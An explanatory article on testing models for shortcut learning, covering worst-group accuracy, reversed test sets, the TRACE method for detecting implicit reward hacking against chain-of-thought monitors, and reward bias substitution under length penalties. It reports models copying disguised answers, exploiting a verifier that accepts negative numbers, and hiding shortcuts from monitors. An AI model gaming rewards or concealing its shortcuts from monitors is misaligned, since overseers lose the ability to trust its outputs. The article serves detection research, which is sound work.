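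| Model | Inputs that fit the correlation (95%) | Inputs that break it (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the spurious feature | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Uses the target feature, with some errors | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A developer who compared models by overall accuracy would choose the one that relies on the shortcut. A larger test set from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

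### Groups, reversals and pairs

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy separately for each group of inputs. A common summary is the error rate on the worst group minus the average error rate. This gap is 0.95 for the first model in the table and zero for the second. Calculating it requires labels for the spurious feature in the test data and enough inputs in the rare groups. In a test set of 1,000 inputs, only 50 would break the correlation, so an accuracy of 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 14 points. If the correlation is perfect, the test set has no such inputs. A low score on a rare group can also have causes other than the shortcut, as it did with HANS.

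Another option is to build a test set with the correlation reversed. If 95% of its inputs break the correlation, the first model's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, while the second model's stays at 94%. This requires finding or writing many unusual inputs.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reversal on models they had trained on maths problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. To identify responses that relied on this hint, they replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model now failed. This test is stricter than deleting the hint, because a model that can solve the problem but copies the hint when it is there would still succeed after the deletion, but would fail when given a wrong hint.

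The model needs to do well on both the ordinary and the reversed test sets. If a remedy overcorrects, the model could learn the opposite of the shortcut, and it would still do well on the reversed set.

One can test the model on counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the spurious feature. If the model's response changes within a pair, it still depends on that feature, so the check works even when nobody knows the right answer. But it must be possible to edit the feature without changing the right answer, which rules out features the answer depends on, such as negation.

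A model can also pass this test without having learned the task. In the film task, a model that always complains passes because it treats both members of every pair alike. Comparing only average accuracy can hide the cue's effect. If adding the cue turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers changed. The pairs also cover only the contexts the tester thought of, so they could miss a shortcut that an inoculated model still uses when it sees the training instruction.

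### Right answers for the wrong reason

All three tests can miss a shortcut if they look only at the final answer. Yang and colleagues show why with a formula for the chance that an agent answers question x correctly:

P(correct | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) · P(correct | x, T),

where π(T | x) is the probability that the agent chooses tool T. Suppose the agent solves a maths problem equally often with and without a web search. The last factor is then the same for both choices, so the chance of a correct answer doesn't depend on how often the agent searches. This is why their counterfactual test counted tool calls instead of correct answers.

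The tester has to decide which intermediate actions to record and which of them the task required. With a reasoning model, the tester could read the written reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out the shortcut. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model made a mistake in its working and still arrived at the answer given in the hint, without mentioning the hint.

### How early does the model know the answer?

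Wang and colleagues call this *implicit reward hacking* and detect it with a method called TRACE, which doesn't rely on the content of the model's reasoning. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that uses the loophole should be able to earn the reward long before the end of its written reasoning.

To test this, they cut the reasoning off at different points and force the model to answer immediately. For maths, they sample five answers at each point and average the rewards. They then plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and use the area under the curve as the score.

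| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Model that copies a hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

These rewards are invented, but they show the expected pattern. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores higher than the model's average before RL.

TRACE was compared with a *monitor*, a larger language model that reads the full reasoning and looks for signs of cheating. In one test, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had learned to use disguised answers in maths problems. TRACE reached an F-score close to 1, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In a similar test on coding problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE's F-score also rose above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the maths training problems contained a hint. The length of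 the reasoning didn't distinguish models that cheated from those that didn't.

In another experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number as a correct answer. The model learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of its final answer, so the monitor had little to detect. TRACE caught the shortcut because the model also gave negative answers when forced to stop reasoning early.

The method can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two clusters by their TRACE scores and had a language model compare the clusters. The model correctly identified the problem IDs as the loophole, but failed when they formed the clusters from the monitor's judgements instead.

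Reading the model's reasoning works better when using the shortcut requires some reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced a hint such as "12" with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to write out the steps, and a large monitor could detect them. The two methods therefore partly complement each other.

TRACE has several blind spots:

- It needs written reasoning. One small model learned to skip the reasoning entirely, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could assess it.
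- It works poorly on tasks where a model can guess the answer, such as multiple-choice questions.
- If the model already exploits the loophole before RL, the threshold is too high and the method misses cases.
- A model that keeps writing after it has found the right answer gets a high score without cheating.

Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to delay the sign of cheating until the end of the reasoning, though they haven't tested this. TRACE is designed for shortcuts that save effort, so there is no reason to expect it to detect padding an answer, which saves none.

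### Is the shortcut in one part of the network?

If a shortcut were confined to a few layers, a developer could inspect or retrain just those. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined this way in image classifiers. They planted correlations in three datasets, for example by blending a small handwritten digit that matched the label into the corner of each picture. They then trained some parts of the same network on clean data and others on the altered data.

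Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network gets 10% of clean test images wrong after clean training and 40% wrong after training on the altered data. Swapping the lower layers separates two ways those layers could contribute to the extra 30 percentage points of error.

- *Core feature forgetting.* Combine lower layers trained on altered data with upper layers trained on clean data. If the error rate is 25%, the lower layers cause 15 points of extra error even though the upper layers never saw the correlation. They have lost some of the information needed for the real task.
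- *Spurious feature encoding.* Combine clean lower layers with upper layers trained on altered data. If the error rate is 20%, clean lower layers have removed 20 points of error, because they make the spurious feature less available to the layers above.

The two figures come from separate comparisons, so they don't have to add up to 30.

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each of four types of network into six blocks and found that no single block accounted for the whole effect. The early blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, while the later blocks mostly forgot the real one. The blocks also depended on one another, since their separate contributions to forgetting generally added up to less than the total, and their contributions to encoding generally added up to more. The pattern varied a great deal with the dataset and the type of network, so finding the shortcut in one model is little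 help in locating it in another.

This is a problem for last-layer retraining, which can't recover a target feature that earlier layers have lost. However, the study covered only image classifiers. Its method also requires a clean version of the training data and repeated training, so it is useful for studying how shortcuts form but not for quickly checking a finished model.

### When correcting one bias makes another worse

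Checking a corrected reward model is harder than checking a classifier because the reward model is used to train another model, the policy. Developers usually test the reward model on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the *audit distribution*. But the policy writes new responses, which form the *policy-induced distribution*. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how a correction can succeed on the audit distribution and fail on the policy-induced one.

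Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of a points for each unit of length, and a developer subtracts exactly that bonus. On the audit data, the corrected reward no longer depends on length, and its dependence on every other feature is unchanged. But the policy can't change length alone, because length goes together with other features in the responses it tends to write. In a simplified linear case, the correction changes the average confidence of the policy's answers by

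−ρ · a/β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, β is the price of moving away from that model, and both features are in standard deviations. If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, perhaps because hedging takes extra words, then ρ is negative and confidence rises. With ρ = −0.5, a = 0.4 and β = 0.2, it rises by a full standard deviation. The reward for confidence itself doesn't appear in the formula, so measuring it on the audit data wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer needs to know ρ, and a fixed benchmark may contain responses with a quite different correlation.

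Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction shifts the policy towards another spurious feature and fails to improve its true quality. They tested for it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four copies for each value of λ.

| | Before RL | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
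|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But at λ = 8, the model answered far fewer open questions correctly while reporting slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. RL without the penalty caused none of these changes. The model's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objected, a form of sycophancy, didn't change significantly.

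The model became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. It isn't clear why accuracy fell so much, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the model refused more questions. They also didn't check directly whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence in the policy's responses, though other work shows that reward models favour confident answers.

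The strong penalty also overcorrected the preference for length. RL without a penalty made the average response 12 tokens longer than the starting model's, while λ = 8 made it 22 tokens shorter. λ = 4 brought the length roughly back to its starting level, but the changes in confidence and accuracy were then too small to be clear with four runs. So the experiment gives good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that just removing a length bias does.

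*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) had already described a similar problem in computer vision, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. Gradient starvation may explain this. Removing the easiest feature restores the error signal for the others, but the next easiest feature may be spurious too.

### Why audit scores can't settle the question

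Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the audit data can always distinguish success from substitution. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model. The reward model, correction and audit data are the same, so each audit score is the same in all four. The table gives the results of the correction for β = 1, with one free value in the third row set to 0.1.

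| Correlation of length with another spurious feature | Correlation of length with true quality | Change in the other feature | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data lacks information about the responses that the policy will write, so adding more test examples, or even knowing the true quality of every response in the data, wouldn't help.

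Audit scores can still be informative despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting policy fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for PPO. The proof also assumes that the audit data differ from the starting model's responses. A developer who audits those responses instead can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

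A second theorem states that one can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other spurious features in the policy's responses before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes. It is difficult to apply in practice because developers lack a good measure of true quality.

A test of one published method, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), shows the gap without any RL. The method estimates how reward rises with length across a whole set of responses and subtracts the trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, then used each one to pick the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. On general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses. But picking the best response only involves comparisons within a prompt, where the correlation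 strengthened slightly, from an average of 0.10 to 0.12.

The effect on quality was mixed. On school maths problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by at most 0.6 points for the others. A method by Fein and colleagues estimates the effect of length from long and short responses to the same prompt. It improved the chosen responses to general instructions for four of the five reward models.

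Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including PRISM, didn't measure how the correction changed the quality of a policy's responses. So none of the 30 showed that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. The methods may still have worked, since few researchers had been looking for this problem.

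### What a proper check costs

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward by using it in a short RL training run or, with less compute, by generating many responses to each prompt and selecting the ones it scores highest. Either way, the developer should compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward, using at least two starting models from different families. The comparison should cover response quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality has to be independent of the reward, or it may repeat the same mistakes.

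They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a change in the policy's behaviour comes from removing the bias or from weaker optimisation.

Checking a small model takes a modest amount of compute. The length-penalty experiment took twelve training runs, and the selection test needed 64 responses per prompt but no training of the policy. For a large model, even a short RL run for each candidate correction would take a lot of compute, and every extra feature needs its own reliable measure. Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. With twenty independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has.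 Tracking only three features lowers the chance to 14%, but misses a bias that moves to a fourth.
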